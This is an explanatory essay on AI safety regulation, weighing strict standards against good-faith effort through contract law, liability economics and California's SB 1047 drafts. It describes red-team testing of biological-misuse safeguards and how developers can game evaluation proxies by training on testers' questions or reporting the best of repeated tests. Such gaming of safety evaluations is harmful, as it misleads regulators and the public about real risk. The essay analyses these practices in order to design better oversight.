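# Should AI safety frameworks be judged by good-faith effort or by whether their standards are met?

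## What counts as trying and what counts as complying

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish safety frameworks that set out how they will assess catastrophic risks from their models and what they will do to limit them. Some of the standards in these frameworks are hard to meet with current methods, so a developer can work honestly and competently towards one and still miss it. This raises the question of whether a regulator should accept the attempt, and whether it should be enough under the developer's own framework. People who write contracts, food-safety rules and pollution laws have had to answer the same question, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

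Suppose a developer's framework requires its next model to resist misuse for making biological weapons. When expert testers try to get dangerous help from the model, no more than 1 in 1,000 attempts may succeed. The developer spends a year on safeguards. It trains the model to refuse, builds a second model to screen the answers, and hires biologists to try to get past both. In the last round of testing before release, 12 in 1,000 attempts succeed. Nobody lied or cut corners, but the success rate is twelve times what the standard allows.

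Real frameworks have the same outline as the invented example, usually with fewer numbers. The first appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had published one by the time METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, surveyed them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A capability threshold describes what a model must be able to do before the developer treats it as dangerous. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for instance, is meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat. Safeguards are the protections that the developer promises once a model crosses the threshold, mainly against theft of the model and misuse by its users. Decision rules connect thresholds to safeguards. The firmest kind is a gate, which forbids training or release until a stated condition is met. METR found conditions for halting deployment in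 nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight (Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that METR counted). A developer may pass a gate by making a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the invented example, the developer would have to explain why 12 successes are tolerable, perhaps because it watches accounts closely enough to catch the people who get through.

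The developer writes its own safety framework, including the standard it may later miss. Missing it used to risk only the company's reputation. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that under California's SB 53, a large developer can now also be fined for breaking its own framework.

Whether the developer in the example complied depends on what the rule required. What happens to a developer that falls short is a separate question, and much of the confusion about "good-faith effort" comes from people treating the two as one.

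### What the rule requires

The rule in this case is performance-based, meaning that it requires a result and leaves the method to the regulated firm. The developer could have used any safeguards it liked, provided that 999 attacks in 1,000 failed. A process-based rule requires planning, testing, documentation or review without fixing the result. For example, it might require the developer to have outside biologists attack the model for eight weeks before release, then record their findings and present them to a senior committee. The developer could comply with that rule even if the findings included all 12 successful attacks. A prescriptive rule requires a named measure, such as an output filter of a specified design on every conversation. The developer would also have complied with that rule if the filter was running.

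In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator intervenes. Process-based rules (which they call "management-based") apply when the firm plans, prescriptive rules ("technology-based") when it acts, and performance-based rules when it produces an output. Coglianese and Lazer argue that process-based rules work best where firms differ greatly and the regulator has trouble observing their output.

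Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, point out that a car's braking system can be given the standard braking test whether or not it contains AI. A general-purpose model has no such test, because it has so many uses that an outside regulator could hardly list the bad outputs, let alone monitor them. Coglianese and Crum would therefore rely mainly on process rules and add narrow prescriptive ones where the risk is well specified, such as requiring a chatbot to offer a crisis line when someone asks how to self-harm.

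Biological misuse falls between the brakes and the all-purpose chatbot. The harm is specific enough that testers can attack the safeguards and count how often they succeed. But the count depends on who the testers are and how long they had. Twelve successes in 1,000 attempts by unmotivated contractors is a different finding from 12 in 1,000 by the best attackers in the field. A performance rule for AI safeguards therefore needs a testing procedure to make its number meaningful.

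Regulators also combine the types. Under the food-safety system known as HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points), an American meat plant must identify the hazards at each stage of processing, set a limit for every point where it can control one, monitor those points and correct any deviation. The plant chooses the limits and doesn't need prior approval for its plan. These requirements concern only process, but Coglianese and Lazer note that a plant can violate the regulation either by having an inadequate plan or by shipping contaminated food.

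A rule's specificity also matters, whichever type it belongs to. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" with a rule that names the exact evaluation protocol. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but are harder to police. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and making them more specific over time. That proposal depends heavily on the oversight, because under a vague standard a miss can pass as compliance, and then no one has to excuse it. For example, OpenAI's framework, in the version that METR surveyed, allows deployment of a High-capability model once the risks are "sufficiently minimized". A developer could plausibly claim that 12 in 1,000 meets that standard.

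### What happens after a miss

A strict duty is one that a developer breaches whenever the requirement is unmet, however hard it tried. (Lawyers are not consistent about the word. Canadian courts call this absolute liability, and use "strict" for offences where a defendant can still escape by proving care.) The alternative is to let effort excuse the miss. Either treatment can go with any type of rule:

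| What the rule requires | Strict: effort is no excuse | Softened: effort can excuse |
|---|---|---|
| A result: at most 1 attack in 1,000 succeeds | Testers succeed 12 times. The developer is in breach, whatever it spent on safeguards. | Testers succeed 12 times. The regulator excuses the developer, because no competent firm would have done better that year. |
| A procedure: eight weeks of outside testing before release | A scheduling mistake leaves the testers six weeks. The developer is in breach, even if every attack failed. | The testing firm collapses after six weeks and the developer cannot find another in time. The regulator excuses it. |
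| A named measure: a specified filter on every conversation | A faulty update switches the filter off for one night. The developer is in breach. | The same update fails, but the developer had tested it properly and repaired it at once. The regulator excuses it. |

Performance rules are not always stricter than process rules. The table allows for a strict process rule that a developer can break even though its model is perfectly safe, and for a softened performance rule that a developer can meet even though its model leaks.

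Contract lawyers have a settled way to draw this line. The *Principles of International Commercial Contracts* (UNIDROIT, 2004), a set of model rules from an intergovernmental body, distinguishes a duty to achieve a specific result from a duty of best efforts. A distributor that promises 15,000 sales and makes 13,000 has failed to perform, and only force majeure, roughly an event beyond its control, can excuse the failure. A distributor that instead promises its best efforts to expand sales has to advertise, visit customers and provide proper service, but doesn't have to reach a particular number of sales.

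When the wording leaves it unclear whether a party promised a result or only diligence, UNIDROIT would have a judge consider the price, the risk normally involved in achieving the result, and how much the other party can influence it. A promise to deliver 20 tons of steel on 30 June is a promise of a result. A space agency that agrees to put a satellite into orbit, when 22% of past launches have failed, promises only the diligence that such launches require.

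A misuse safeguard looks much more like the satellite than the steel, and a developer could fairly cite the comparison, but the cases differ in two ways. The satellite's owner knew the odds and agreed to a price, whereas the people whom a biological weapon would harm have agreed to nothing. And the space agency has contracted to launch, while a developer is usually free to wait. A developer can't guarantee that a safeguard will work by a given date, but it can guarantee that it will hold the model back until the safeguard works, and a strict duty attached to a gate requires only that. Holding the model back may be expensive, but a developer can always do it.

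### What the regulator has to prove

Under a strict duty the regulator proves the miss and stops. The test log with 12 successes in it is the whole case.

To show that a developer breached a duty of best efforts, the regulator must show that the developer did too little. UNIDROIT defines best efforts as the effort that a reasonable person of the same kind would make in the same circumstances, and a highly specialised firm owes more than an unsophisticated one. Trans-Lex's *Best efforts undertakings*, an entry in a collection of transnational commercial law, gives nearly the same definition. Despite the word "best", the duty does not require everything that the firm could conceivably have done.

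In practice, a best-efforts standard comes close to reasonable care, which means the precautions a sensible developer would take, judged objectively rather than by intent. A firm owes best efforts because it promised them, whereas negligence law requires reasonable care of almost everyone. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) examines what reasonable care would require of AI developers. Not knowing a commonly used technique would be no excuse, and neither would matching the rest of the industry if the whole industry lagged behind. But courts would not expect a developer to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice.

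Choi suspects that a more lenient test, customary care, may suit AI better while methods are still changing. Doctors and lawyers are already held to this test, which they fail only by departing from an established practice in their field. In the invented case, if the developer's rivals all ship models that leak at about 12 in 1,000, the developer would pass under customary care but may still fail under reasonable care. Because there are only a dozen or so companies to compare, a handful of competitors can set the practice by which they are judged.

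A private plaintiff would face a further obstacle, because negligence requires carelessness to have caused an actual injury, and a failed test injures nobody. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone. The police can issue a ticket, but nobody has grounds to sue. A regulator enforcing a framework, like the police, can act without an injury.

Good faith means honest intent to comply. To show that a developer lacked it, a regulator must prove what people believed or intended, for example that managers knew the safeguard was failing or never intended to hold the release. The evidence is in private messages and people's memories. A team that sincerely trusts a sloppy test has good faith but doesn't take reasonable care, while a team that thinks the whole exercise is theatre but carries it out competently takes reasonable care without good faith. For anyone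 worried about the 12 successes, the second team is preferable.

### Five places where effort can enter

Slack is the gap between what a standard requires and what the regulator or framework accepts in practice. If the model in the example is released unchanged, the slack is 11 successful attacks per 1,000. Effort can create slack at five points in a regime, and the amount varies considerably between them.

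Effort counts most generously when it is the content of the duty itself. Suppose the framework had required only best efforts to keep successful attacks below 1 in 1,000. Then a rate of 12 in 1,000 would not in itself be a breach, and the regulator would have to show that the developer's work fell short. There would be no fixed ceiling either, so if sensible developers could manage only 50 in 1,000 that year, 50 would comply. Trans-Lex notes that commercial parties sometimes use best-efforts clauses to weaken a main obligation whose outcome is uncertain.

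Effort can instead come in as a defence. The duty stays at 1 in 1,000, but a developer that misses it can escape liability by proving that it took reasonable care. On paper this tolerates the same leak as a best-efforts duty, but the burden of proof falls on the developer. It holds the test logs and emails, and it loses if they leave the matter in doubt. A safe harbour, which protects a firm from liability if it follows a specified practice, goes further because it settles the question of care in advance. In ordinary negligence, as Choi describes it, compliance with a recognised standard is persuasive but not conclusive evidence of care. Under a safe harbour, compliance is conclusive, even when attackers have long since learned to get around the practice.

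A regime can also wait to consider effort until it sets the penalty. A developer that misses the standard is still publicly found in breach, but it pays less if it tried hard. The legal standard stays just as strict, but the financial incentive to meet it may be much weaker, since a company that expects a small fine can treat it as a fee for releasing the model. It then matters more whether the regulator can also order the model off the market than how large the discount is.

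An exemption for honest statements applies to what the developer said and does not change the safeguard. Suppose that before the final round the developer had announced, falsely but sincerely, that its model met the standard. The exemption would protect it from a charge of misleading the public, without increasing the permitted leak. But it would also make the information everyone else depends on less reliable, to a degree that depends on the exemption's wording. If honesty alone is enough, a developer that tests lightly can honestly make more favorable claims than one that tests thoroughly. Requiring the belief to be reasonable as well would remove most of that advantage.

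Finally, a regulator can leave the text as it is and decline to enforce it. The EU has done this openly with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that spells out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. In its questions and answers on the Code, the European Commission promised that for a year from 2 August 2025 its AI Office would not treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they failed to implement all of them immediately. The office would "consider them to act in good faith" and help them towards full compliance. The Commission's *General FAQ* is more guarded and says only that the office will "not necessarily" find a breach. The reason it gives is that the Code came out only on 10 July 2025 and measures such as cybersecurity take time to build.

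Good faith is presumed in this arrangement, and no signatory had to show what it believed or had tried. While the leniency lasts, the regulator can excuse as much of a shortfall as it likes, even a failure to meet any of the standard, and someone who read only the Code would not know this. But the duty remains intact, and the regulator can withdraw the leniency without changing the text. In January 2026, Kodama and Chen told developers' staff to expect enforcement from that August.

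## What economic theory says about excusing reasonable effort

If effort excuses a developer for missing a standard, the developer pays for the effort and other people bear the remaining risk. Economists have studied this division mostly through two rules of accident law. Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less than reasonable care. Excusing competent effort works much like negligence, while a duty to meet the standard regardless of effort is much like strict liability, except that a developer can breach the duty before it has harmed anyone.

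An invented example is enough to show most of the results. A developer is about to release a model that could help someone cause $10bn of harm, and it can choose between three levels of safeguards:

| Safeguards | Cost | Chance of the harm | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $200m | $200m |
| Moderate | $10m | 0.5% | $50m | $60m |
| Strong | $30m | 0.1% | $10m | $40m |

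Strong safeguards are best for society. They cost $20m more than moderate ones and remove another $40m of expected harm.

### Care, and how much risky activity to undertake

Suppose a court accepts moderate safeguards as reasonable effort. A developer that spends $10m on them is then safe from liability and would gain nothing by spending another $20m on strong safeguards. It therefore chooses moderate safeguards, and society bears expected costs of $60m instead of $40m. Under strict liability, a developer with enough money to pay for the harm would bear all the costs in the last column, so it would choose strong safeguards.

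The problem here comes from the court's low standard of care, not from negligence itself. If only strong safeguards counted as reasonable, the developer could spend $30m on them and owe nothing, or spend $10m on weaker ones and expect to pay another $50m in damages. It would choose strong safeguards under negligence, as it would under strict liability. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) shows that both rules lead injurers to take proper care if courts know the right level of care and can tell whether a defendant took it.

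A court applying negligence would need to know roughly what is in the table, which is a lot to assume for AI safeguards. Under strict liability, only the developer has to know it.

The second problem, and Shavell's main point, is that people drive too much under negligence even when courts set the standard of care correctly. Careful drivers still sometimes hit pedestrians. Under negligence a careful driver doesn't pay for those accidents, so he ignores them when he decides how much to drive, and will go out on a whim. Taxi firms have the same incentive. Their fares leave out the cost of the accidents that careful drivers cause, so rides are too cheap and people take too many. Under strict liability, drivers and taxi firms pay for those accidents too, so they cut back on driving.

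In the example, strong safeguards still leave $10m of expected harm. Suppose the developer collects the full value of the release, $35m. Under negligence with the correct bar, it spends $30m on safeguards, keeps $5m and goes ahead, although the release costs society $40m. With the lenient bar, it would go ahead with any release worth more than $10m, at a cost to society of $60m. Under strict liability, it would also pay for the harm, so it would shelve any release worth less than $40m. Excusing reasonable effort therefore affects how many risky models a developer releases as well as how well it protects each one.

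Shavell's result for strict liability holds when only the injurer can reduce the risk. He proves that if pedestrians can also reduce it, by looking both ways or staying at home, no liability rule based on care and harm leads both drivers and pedestrians to behave efficiently, because that would require each of them to bear the whole loss. Catastrophic misuse of AI is close to the case where only the injurer can reduce the risk, since people can do little to protect themselves from an engineered pathogen. Market pressure won't help much. In Shavell's analysis it can make sellers more careful when the victims are customers who know the risk, but most victims of a biological attack would have no dealings with the developer.

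### Developers that cannot pay

Strict liability worked in the example because the developer could pay $10bn. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examines injurers who cannot. An injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly as it would treat one of $30,000, since it will lose everything in either case. A developer with $500m in assets will therefore treat a $10bn disaster as a $500m one. The next table gives the costs that the developer itself expects, and it will choose the lowest figure in each column:

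| Safeguards | Strict liability, can pay in full | Strict liability, $500m in assets | Effort test met by moderate safeguards, $500m in assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200m | $10m | $10m |
| Moderate | $60m | $12.5m | $10m |
| Strong | $40m | $30.5m | $30m |

Under strict liability, the $500m developer installs no safeguards, because moderate safeguards would cost $10m and reduce its expected payments by only $7.5m. This is the worst outcome in the first table, at a cost to society of $200m, even though strict liability sounds like the toughest rule.

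The last column gives a reason to credit effort. Shavell shows that limited assets weaken the incentive to take care less under negligence than under strict liability, because proper care removes liability under negligence but only makes it less likely under strict liability. Under the effort test, a developer with exactly $500m is indifferent between no safeguards and moderate ones. With $600m, it installs moderate safeguards under the effort test (an expected cost of $10m, against $12m for none), but still installs nothing under strict liability ($12m, against $13m for moderate safeguards). Similarly, strict liability leads the developer to install strong safeguards only if it has at least $5bn, whereas an effort test that only strong safeguards satisfy does so from $4bn.

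So the effort test has a real advantage, but only for a fairly narrow band of developers. That advantage also depends on Shavell's assumption that taking care doesn't reduce the money available to victims. According to a later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money. In the example, the safeguards are so cheap relative to the developer's assets that subtracting their price hardly changes the figures.

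Compulsory insurance is one way to make a poor developer take as much care as a rich one. An insurer that can see the developer's safeguards will charge $200m, $50m or $10m for cover, depending on how strong they are. The developer then faces the same costs as society and chooses strong safeguards. If the insurer can't see the safeguards, the premium is the same whatever the developer does, so a fully insured developer has no reason to install any. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concludes that such a developer may take less care than if it had no insurance and stood to lose its own assets. A government could also restrict the activity to firms with enough money, but Shavell points out that this may exclude some firms that should be allowed to take part, since a small firm might be able to cover the expected harm.

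### Requiring the safeguards before release

A gate's effect does not depend on whether a developer could pay for the harm it causes. If the $500m developer may not release the model without strong safeguards, it must either spend the $30m on them or give up the release. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, analyses rules of this kind for risky activities in general.

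Such a rule also works when victims are unlikely to sue. Suppose that investigators can trace an attack to the model only half the time. Even a developer that could pay the full $10bn would then expect to pay $25m in damages with moderate safeguards and $5m with strong ones. Adding the price of the safeguards brings both totals to $35m. If the odds of a lawsuit fell any further, the developer would choose moderate safeguards, but the gate would still require strong ones.

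The regulator in Shavell's model is at a disadvantage because it doesn't know how dangerous each firm is, so it must set the same standard for all of them. Suppose a second developer can buy the same safeguards at the same prices, but its model could cause only $1bn of harm. For this developer, moderate safeguards would cost society $15m in total and strong ones $31m, so moderate ones are best. A regulator that can't tell the two developers apart has to choose between a strong gate for both, which costs $71m in total, and a moderate gate for both, which costs $75m. It should choose the strong gate, although that wastes $16m on the less dangerous model.

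Combining a gate with liability can work better than either alone. If the regulator sets a moderate gate and adds strict liability, and both developers can pay damages, the dangerous one chooses to add strong safeguards while the other stops at moderate ones. The total falls to $55m. Shavell finds that a regulator should generally lower its standard when liability can make up the difference in this way. But this works only if the threat of liability is credible. If both developers had only $500m, neither would go beyond the moderate gate, and the regulator should return to the strong one.

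Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. For catastrophic harm from AI, the ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit favour regulation. Knowledge of the risk favours liability, at least while developers understand their models better than any regulator does.

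A gate does not stop developers from releasing too many systems. A developer that has installed strong safeguards still ignores the remaining $10m of expected harm, so it will release any system worth more than $30m to it.

The larger difficulty comes when nobody has invented strong safeguards yet, because the gate then blocks the release entirely. Releasing with moderate safeguards would have a total cost of $60m. If the release would be worth $100m, society gives up a net gain of $40m, but if it would be worth only $50m, the gate prevents a net loss of $10m. The possibility of giving up a net gain is the best economic case for accepting reasonable effort, and it applies to the situation developers say they are in, where current methods can't meet the standard.

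Usually, though, the developer could also release the model later. If strong safeguards will exist in a year, waiting for them will cost society $40m plus whatever it loses from the delay, so waiting is better if the delay costs less than $20m. The rule also affects how soon strong safeguards appear. A developer that can't release without them earns nothing from its model until somebody invents them, so it has much more reason to fund the research than a developer that may release with moderate safeguards. The regulator will also usually have to ask the developer whether strong safeguards are feasible, and the developer saves $20m if it says no.

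### Why regulators cannot simply wait for results

All this assumes that someone can observe how good the safeguards are. Developers can't be judged by whether their models cause rare disasters, though that would be simpler, because even developers with poor safeguards will usually cause none.

If each release has a chance *p* of causing the harm, the chance that *n* independent releases all avoid it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 0.1%, a regulator needs a run of harmless releases long enough that it would have at most a 5% chance of occurring if *p* were 0.1%. Setting 0.999ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000 releases. If twelve companies each released five models a year and pooled their records, this would take 50 years. The models and safeguards would have changed many times by then, so the early releases would be weak evidence about the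 later ones.

Shorter records are almost useless for telling moderate safeguards from strong ones. Over 100 releases, a developer with moderate safeguards has a 61% chance of a clean record, and one with strong safeguards has a 90% chance. Without any safeguards, 100 releases would produce at least one disaster 87% of the time, so a regulator could detect a complete absence of safeguards, but only after $10bn or more in damage.

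Regulators therefore use proxies, which are events that they can easily observe and that should correlate with the harm. The standard in the earlier example, that no more than 1 attack in 1,000 should succeed, is a proxy. If testers make 3,000 attempts on a safeguard before release and all of them fail, the same arithmetic shows with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts of that kind would succeed. It doesn't show how often a determined group would succeed with methods the testers never tried, or how often a success in the laboratory would lead to a disaster outside it.

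A firm can also improve its score on a proxy without reducing the risk, as carmakers have done with vehicle tests. A developer might train its model on the testers' favourite questions or hire weaker testers. Repeating the test may also be enough. Suppose the limit is 1 success in 1,000 attempts, but the model's true rate is 3 in 1,000. If the model passes a test of 1,000 attempts when there is no more than one success, it will pass by chance about a fifth of the time. A developer that runs the test five times and reports only the best result will pass about two times in three, even if it ran each test honestly.

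### When evidence of effort is worth having

Since results come too rarely and firms can game proxies, should a regulator also look at how hard the developer tried? The standard answer comes from Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), which studies pay. An employer can see a worker's output but not the worker's effort, and output also depends on luck. If pay depends on output alone, the worker bears the risk of bad luck. If pay is fixed, the worker has no financial reason to make an effort. Holmström asked when pay should also depend on another signal, such as a supervisor's report.

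He found that the contract should use the signal whenever it carries information about effort that the output doesn't. In symbols, let *f*(*x*, *y* | *a*) be the probability of output *x* and signal *y* when the worker's effort is *a*. The signal is worthless if *f* can be split into *g*(*x*, *y*) × *h*(*x* | *a*), because the signal is then equally likely at every level of effort for a given output. Otherwise even a noisy signal improves the contract.

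This is a strong argument for looking at what developers do when harms are rare. Suppose a release has a 99.5% chance of avoiding disaster with moderate safeguards and a 99.9% chance with strong ones. One release without a disaster then raises the odds that the safeguards are strong by less than half a percent. Now suppose inspectors examine the safeguards and report "strong" for 90% of strong safeguards and 20% of moderate ones. A report of "strong" multiplies the odds by 4.5, so it is far more informative than the clean release, even though the inspectors make plenty of mistakes.

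The same reasoning rules out much of what firms might offer as proof of effort. If a careless developer could produce the same 300-page risk assessment as a careful one, the document is not evidence of care, however much it cost to write. Money spent and hours worked are only slightly better evidence, since a developer can spend both on the wrong things. Evidence of effort deserves more credit the harder it would be to produce without doing the work.

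Holmström's employer is deciding what to pay, and the closest equivalent for a regulator is deciding what to fine. Deciding whether a model may be released is a different problem. In the earlier example, 12 of 1,000 attacks succeeded after a year of honest work. That work is a good reason not to impose the maximum fine. But it gives the regulator no reason to think that fewer of the next 1,000 attacks will succeed, and the safety of the release depends on how many do.

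Rewarding effort creates its own problem when the regulator can see only some of it. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmström and Paul Milgrom consider a worker with several tasks, of which the employer can measure only a few. Paying more for the measured tasks draws the worker's time away from the others. If schools pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, for example, they will drill for the test and spend less time on curiosity or clear thinking, which the test doesn't cover. Holmström and Milgrom show that weak incentives can be better than strong ones in such jobs, and that a fixed wage is sometimes best.

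A safety team has the same problem. It can spend its week raising the model's refusal rate on a standard set of questions or looking for undiscovered kinds of attack. A regulator can't count the hours a good engineer spent searching without finding anything as easily as it can count refusals. If it gives credit for refusals, the team will work on the refusal rate and neglect the search for new attacks. Giving credit for completed forms would create the same imbalance. The more a developer gains from an effort defence, the more it will concentrate on the kinds of effort that are easiest to document.

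### What vague standards do to care

"Reasonable effort" is also vague, and a developer has to choose its safeguards before it knows how a court or regulator will interpret the phrase. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) analyses how this uncertainty affects a firm that maximises expected profit.

Let *x* be the amount of risk that the firm takes, *B*(*x*) its benefit from taking it and *L*(*x*) the expected harm to others. The firm doesn't know where the court will draw the line, only the probability *F*(*x*) that the line will fall below *x*, in which case it must pay for all the harm. Its expected gain is *B*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*(*x*). At the level of risk that is best for society, *x*\*, the firm's gain from taking slightly more risk is

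[1 − *F*(*x*\*)] *L*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*) *L*(*x*\*).

The term before the minus sign is the share of the extra harm that the firm expects not to pay for, which pushes the firm towards too little care. The term after it is the increased chance of having to pay full damages, which pushes the firm towards too much. Vagueness can therefore lead to either too little care or too much.

Both distortions can arise with the three safeguards. Suppose a developer that can pay in full thinks a court has a 40% chance of rejecting moderate safeguards and a 10% chance of rejecting strong ones. Moderate safeguards cost it $10m plus 40% of the $50m expected harm, or $30m in total. Strong ones cost it $31m, so it chooses moderate safeguards. Now suppose courts would reject strong safeguards 80% of the time, but the developer could spend $36m on an elaborate version that courts would reject only 10% of the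 time. The elaborate version lowers the chance of harm only from 0.1% to 0.09%, but the developer buys it because its own expected cost falls from $38m to $36.9m. The cost to society rises from $40m to $45m.

Developers often warn that vague rules will make them too cautious. That can happen to a firm that can pay for the harm it causes, but it is much less likely for one that can't. A developer with $500m in assets and strong safeguards has an expected liability of at most $0.5m, so it would never spend $6m to avoid that liability. It still faces pressure to take too little care.

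This is a drawback of starting with broad principles and making them specific later, as Schuett and colleagues recommend. Some of the drawback may also grow with time. *Probabilistic Compliance*, a law article, finds that lower uncertainty tends to make firms take more compliant positions, and that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over the years. It suggests that the regulator either clarify the law or keep repeating that it is ambiguous.

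Larger fines are a cruder response. Economists have traditionally recommended dividing the fine by the probability of punishment, so a firm with a one-in-four chance of being fined would pay four times as much. Calfee and Craswell show that this multiplier is correct if the fine covers only the harm beyond what the law allows, but too large if the fine covers all the harm. In some of those cases, the best multiplier is below one.

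### When a low standard is worse than none

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe conditions under which weak regulation is worse than none. A regulator that sets an easy standard because it doubts firms can meet a demanding one might therefore do harm. "Weak" here means a low standard with strict enforcement, so the result isn't directly about excusing firms that fall short despite reasonable effort, but it has a consequence for regimes that do excuse them.

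Their model has two firms. A general-purpose developer builds a model and brings it to safety level β₀, and a specialist then adapts it for some use and raises its safety to β₁. The final product earns more revenue the safer it is, and the developer receives a share δ of that revenue. Each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. In the simplest version, with the other constants equal to one, the developer earns δβ₁ − β₀² and the specialist earns (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)². Both firms know all of this in advance, and either can decline to take part.

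With no regulation and an equal split of revenue, the developer brings safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.5, and each earns about 0.19. If the regulator then requires only the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, slightly less than the product's existing safety, the developer spends nothing on safety because it knows the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever state the model arrives in. The specialist does all the safety work and stops at the legal minimum. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to about 0.25, and the specialist earns almost nothing.

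Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this form, some standard reduces safety, provided that both firms receive part of the revenue. The standard must apply to the specialist alone and lie below the level of safety the firms would have reached on their own. If the firms split revenue equally, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and one just above 0.375 reduces it by about a quarter, but a standard at or above 0.5 cannot reduce it. Regulating both firms can make both better off. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

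Leniency could turn a safe standard into a harmful one. Suppose the law requires a safety level of 0.55 from specialists, but everyone knows that the regulator will excuse an honest attempt that reaches 0.45. The firms will treat 0.45 as the standard. Safety then falls below its unregulated level of 0.5, whereas enforcing 0.55 would have raised it.

How far this applies to catastrophic risk depends mainly on whether safety brings in revenue. It plausibly does for a medical chatbot, because customers will pay for fewer errors. But few customers would pay extra to make an AI model harder for a stranger to turn into a weapon. If they pay nothing extra, firms in the economic model provide no safety without regulation, so even a low standard is an improvement.

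## How laws write effort into their duties

Lawmakers usually decide clause by clause how much effort counts. The same law can hold a developer strictly to its testing plan, require only reasonable care over its safeguards, and excuse an honest mistake in its public statements.

California's first attempt to regulate catastrophic AI risk is the best example of this because the drafts changed so much. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), usually called SB 1047, in February 2024, and the Legislature amended it ten times before passing it in August. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, in later drafts, at a cost of more than $100m. It covered harms on the scale of mass casualties from a biological weapon, or $500m of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

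### Certifying that a model is safe

Under the April draft, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, after allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

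The determination exempted a developer from the bill's other duties, and the developer claimed it by signing a certificate under penalty of perjury. A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train its model, but had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, follow government guidance and industry best practice, and write a safety protocol and implement it "as written". It also had to hold off from training or release while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

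The draft included a good-faith clause because developers judged their own models and some would judge wrongly. A developer that made a "good faith error" about the determination would count as having complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties. The 30 days ran from the end of training, not from the discovery of the mistake, so a developer that found an honest error on day 31 was not protected. A developer that broke its own safety protocol could not use the clause either, because it covered only errors about the determination.

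The developer whose safeguards fail 12 times in 1,000, when its own standard allows one failure, can't claim the exemption because its model has a dangerous biological capability. Its protocol must give "reasonable assurance" that the safeguards will prevent critical harm, and must state its requirements precisely enough for an outsider to check whether the developer followed them. If the protocol allows release only if the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, releasing the model at 12 in 1,000 is a breach, even if the developer spent a year working honestly to meet the standard.

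### Reasonable assurance

By June the California Legislature had renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". The developer now had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability, rather than exclude the possibility of one. Under the draft, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

Despite that sentence, opponents kept claiming that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe, as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) describes. A group of Caltech researchers called this virtually impossible, and it is, but the bill did not require it.

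The June draft also covered developers that were sincere but careless. An exemption was unreasonable, and gave no protection, if the developer had overlooked a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. A problem was foreseeable if, by the time of release, another developer of a comparable model had identified it, or a government body or a testing organisation it cited had done so. Developers therefore could not plead ignorance of what the rest of the field knew. Read literally, though, the definition also treated them as knowing about weaknesses that a rival had found and kept to itself.

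The good-faith clause remained and took priority. An error that the developer reported in time was not an unreasonable exemption, even if a more careful developer would have avoided it. This can be defended because the developer still had to switch the model off, so forgiving its carelessness added little risk to the public.

The perjury penalty drew the loudest complaints. By June it also covered the compliance certificate that developers without an exemption had to submit each year, and the startup investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Brookings points out that perjury in California requires knowingly stating something false as true. A team that sincerely trusted a bad test would therefore not be committing perjury. Because perjury law punishes only dishonesty, the threat did nothing to make developers more careful.

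### Reasonable care

The most consequential objections came from Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models. It wrote to the Assembly in July that the state should not be able to sue over an inadequate protocol before any harm had occurred. It argued that safety methods were still a matter of research and that the state could easily be wrong about which of them worked. Anthropic had spent months drafting its own policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product.

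Anthropic proposed requiring large developers to publish a safety protocol but letting them decide what it contains. Before a catastrophe, the state would mostly enforce honesty and check that developers had a protocol and implemented it. After one, a developer would share liability if its protocol had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed to the harm.

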